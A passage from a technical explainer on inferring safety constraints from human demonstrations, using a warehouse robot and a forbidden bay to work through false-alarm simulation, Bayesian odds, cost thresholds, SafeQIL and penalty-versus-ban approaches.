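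Passing the check is weak evidence, because a false ban on the bay leaves every delivery possible by the long way.

### Simulating demonstrators who obey no rule

The most informative test asks how often the whole method would return the constraint if it didn't exist:

1. Build a simulated demonstrator with the skill, habits and knowledge measured in real people, in a model of the task that contains only the rules already known.
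2. Decide in advance what counts as returning the constraint, for example any inferred ban that closes the bay.
3. Generate as many demonstrations as the real data contain, on the same tasks.
4. Run the complete method on them, with the same thresholds and the same manual choices.
5. Repeat 100 times and count how often the constraint comes back.
6. Add the constraint to the model and repeat, to see how often the method finds a real one.

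Suppose 13 of every 100 workers can't sketch the way through the bay when asked, and another 5 take the long way out of habit. The researchers simulate 100 data sets, each from one worker, with no rule against entering the bay, and the method returns a ban on it in 18 of them. When they add a real rule, the method finds it in 90 of 100 data sets. In the other 10, it misses the rule because the simulated worker cuts through the bay once.

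A finding is therefore 0.90/0.18 = 5 times as likely with a rule as without one. If similar sites forbid such a bay 20 percent of the time, the odds before the finding are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Then

$$\text{odds of a rule}=0.25\times\frac{0.90}{0.18}=1.25,\qquad P(\text{rule})=\frac{1.25}{2.25}\approx 56\%.$$

If the method had not returned the ban, the odds would be multiplied by 0.10/0.82, and the probability would fall from 20 to 3 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate and the initial probability, assuming the method finds 90 percent of real rules in every case.

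| How often the method returns the ban without a rule | Initial probability 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times in 100 | 9% | 31% | 64% |
| 18 times in 100 | 21% | 56% | 83% |
| 2 times in 100 | 70% | 92% | 98% |

A hundred runs give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Eighteen returns are consistent with a true rate between about 12 and 27 percent, which puts the final probability between 46 and 66 percent. Narrowing this range with more runs takes little effort.

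The choice of simulated flaws matters far more. If the simulated workers make only random mistakes at β = 1, they almost never take ten detours in a row, so the false-alarm rate comes out near zero and a false rule looks certain. Researchers often add random noise because it is easy to program, but doing so tests the method only against the one flaw it already allows for. The simulation should therefore include the flaws the engineer found by asking people and watching them, and a few that nobody has ruled out.

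### Weighing the two errors

At 56 percent, the engineer still has to choose. Let F be what a false ban costs per trip and G the average cost per trip of ignoring a real one. Enforcing the ban is the better choice if

$$p\,G>(1-p)\,F,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{F}{F+G}.$$

Enforcing a false ban adds 2 minutes to each of the robot's trips. Suppose that if the bay is closed to pedestrians and robots, one crossing in 1,000 ends in an accident as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of work. Then G is 10 minutes, and the robot should stay out of the bay if the probability of a rule is above 2/12, or 17 percent. It should therefore stay out if that probability is 56 percent, but not if it is 3 percent.

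As the possible accident gets worse, the threshold drops until almost any suspicion justifies a ban. An engineer who applies this rule to dozens of weak constraints will end up with a robot that can hardly move. F should also include any danger that the ban creates, as when the simulated cars left the road to keep a long gap.

If the ban has a 56 percent chance of being real, enforcing it wastes an expected 0.44 × 2 ≈ 0.9 minutes per trip, or about an hour and a half of robot time a day at 100 trips. It is still worth the engineer's time to ask the site manager, which takes ten minutes, and the robot can keep out of the bay in the meantime.

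A false ban also tends to persist, because a robot that obeys it never enters the bay and so never collects evidence against it. If a later learner treats the robot's runs as demonstrations, the ban will appear better supported as the runs accumulate. Keeping the robot's runs out of the demonstrations prevents this.

### Permitted, forbidden and unknown

A list of prohibitions leaves no room for doubt, since whatever is not on it counts as allowed. Three labels work better.

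| Label | What qualifies | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | People who were following the rules did this, and it is as safe for the robot as it was for them | Uses it freely |
| Forbidden | A sign, a document, a responsible person or a physical inspection confirms the constraint | Never does it |
| Unknown | Everything else, including constraints that rest only on inference | Avoids it when that is cheap, and asks when it isn't |

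For an unknown region, the engineer should also record the probability that a rule applies there, who gave the demonstrations behind that estimate, and which controls and vehicles they used. The next engineer can then tell what to recheck when the robot or the building changes.

In Chou and colleagues' 5 by 5 grid, the demonstrators entered 17 squares, so those are permitted. If we know they took the shortest allowed paths, six of the other eight squares are forbidden and two are unknown. If they may have chosen paths out of habit, all eight are unknown.

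Researchers often treat unknown places as forbidden. Liu, Luo and colleagues write that if no expert visited some places, it is reasonable to infer that they must be unsafe. Two years later, Liu, Xu and colleagues more cautiously call such places likely to be unsafe.

### How a learner can act where nobody has been

A robot will sometimes end up in unknown territory anyway, for instance when a forklift blocks the corridor. Many existing methods handle this badly because they rate a whole run by multiplying the ratings of its steps. A run of 100 steps rated 0.95 each gets 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and a single step rated near zero brings the rating of any run close to zero. After such a step, nothing the robot does can improve the rating, so it has no reason to go back to safety. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the opposite risk, that the learner may take an unfamiliar step if it has a middling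 rating and promises a high reward.

Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges each step separately. It doesn't infer a list of constraints. It learns Q-values, where the Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. A second network estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s belongs with the demonstrated ones. The reward for a step mixes the task reward r_d with a safety penalty:

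$$R=\phi(s)\,r_d(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\,\log\phi(s).$$

In a state that looks just like those in the demonstrations, φ is near 1 and the robot receives the ordinary reward. At φ = 0.01, it receives almost no task reward and a penalty of about 4.6 per step until it returns to states like the demonstrated ones.

SafeQIL also limits the value it assigns to unfamiliar actions. For each unfamiliar state, it finds the closest demonstrated state and takes the value of the demonstrator's action there. Training lowers the learner's estimate for the unfamiliar action if it exceeds that value and otherwise leaves it alone. The text describes using the closest demonstrated state, but the printed formula selects the one with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar.

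The table gives average reward and average safety cost on the four tasks, with the people's results for comparison. Lower cost is better.

| Task | People (reward / cost) | Program that ignores safety | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
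| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30 to 92 percent compared with the program that ignores safety, but it never came close to the human demonstrators' record of no violations, and it earned less reward than they did on three tasks. On the first task, removing the cap on unfamiliar actions left the average safety cost about the same but made it vary much more between training runs. The demonstrators outscored the program that ignores safety at pushing an object, so a constraint learner that compared the two on that task would find no missed reward, because the program is less skilled than the demonstrators.

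In the warehouse, SafeQIL would steer a robot around the bay. The bay looks nothing like the worker's corridor, so φ is low there, and the cap ties the bay's value to what she achieved nearby. Her habit therefore still limits the robot. The difference is that if a forklift forces the robot into the bay, the robot has a reason to return to the corridor. But the limit is encoded in a network's Q-values, so the engineer has no rule to show the site manager.

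### A penalty in place of a prohibition

For unknown regions, a penalty is often better than a ban. A sensible penalty is the expected loss from entering. If there is a 56 percent chance that a rule forbids entering the bay, and ignoring the rule would lose 10 minutes per trip, the penalty is 5.6 minutes. The robot then takes the usual detour, which adds 2 minutes, but cuts through the bay when the detour would add more than 5.6. If someone confirms the rule, the penalty becomes a ban. A penalty is unsuitable when the harm would be severe, because a large enough reward will always outweigh it.

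Researchers disagree about whether a learner needs a separate constraint. Many programs that train a policy under a constraint already turn it into a penalty by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, and they adjust λ until the cost stays within the limit. In constraint inference the learner also chooses the cost function, and doubling λ has the same effect as doubling the cost. Hugessen and colleagues prove that λ is redundant if every positive multiple of a candidate cost function is also a candidate. The learner can then use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a single correction to the known reward.

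They tested this on five simulated robots from the benchmark. Their full version earned more feasible reward than the standard method with a separate λ, and it broke the constraint less often on most statistics. They caution that the two programs differ in other ways, such as the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, so the result doesn't prove that the simpler approach is better in every case.

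Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the correction takes less data to learn. Their upper bound on the data needed is lower for the correction by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. But they object that the correction is only as large as the original environment required. They learned corrections and constraints on four grids where the goal was worth 1, then moved them to versions where it was worth between 2 and 15 and the agent's moves were more random. The new policies entered forbidden squares when they used the corrections, but violations fell to zero when they used the constraints.

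The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they transfer different things. Yue and colleagues add the learned correction to the new reward unchanged. Hugessen and colleagues recommend using the learned function as a constraint on the new task, with a new λ. This avoids the failure that Yue and colleagues found.

But with a ceiling of zero, that recipe turns a mild penalty back into a ban, because every state with a positive learned cost is off limits, however small the cost. One version of Hugessen and colleagues' method pushes the cost toward zero only in states that demonstrators visited and deliberately lets it grow everywhere else. The worker never visited the bay, so that training does nothing to keep the bay's cost low.

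### Passing the constraint to a more capable robot

Yue and colleagues prove that if two environments share some forbidden actions, a hard constraint learned in one will keep an agent away from the shared ones in the other, whatever the new rewards are. Their proof assumes the expert is optimal, and they leave suboptimal experts to future work. If the expert is a worker who never learned the way through the bay, a false ban on the bay also carries over to the new environment.

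They also bound how much reward an agent can lose by using the learned constraint in a new environment. The bound can loosen as the error in the learned cost grows and as the two environments' dynamics (how actions change the state) differ more. A robot that can climb the ledge or brake harder than the demonstrator has different dynamics, so the guarantee is weakest for the robots that would gain most from ignoring her limits.

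The conditions in which the demonstrator drove also matter. The learner recovers the backward reachable tube, which Qadri and colleagues define for the worst disturbance, such as wind or a slippery floor. A constraint learned by a vehicle that must cope with ice would therefore be too strict on a dry road.

Sometimes an engineer can convert the constraint instead of discarding it. When approaching a wall at 10 meters per second, the truck needed 12.5 meters to stop and the car needed 6.25. To convert the truck's constraint for the car, the engineer locates the wall 12.5 meters past the edge of the truck's forbidden region, then sets the edge of the car's region 6.25 meters before the wall.

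This works only if the driver braked as hard as the truck allows. If she prefers to brake at 2 m/s², she starts 25 meters out, and the learner forbids the last 25 meters. The engineer, working from the truck's specification, subtracts only 12.5 and places the wall 12.5 meters too close to the car, which then stays farther back than it needs to. To avoid this, the engineer can measure how hard the same driver brakes for a stop line at a known position and subtract the corresponding stopping distance instead.
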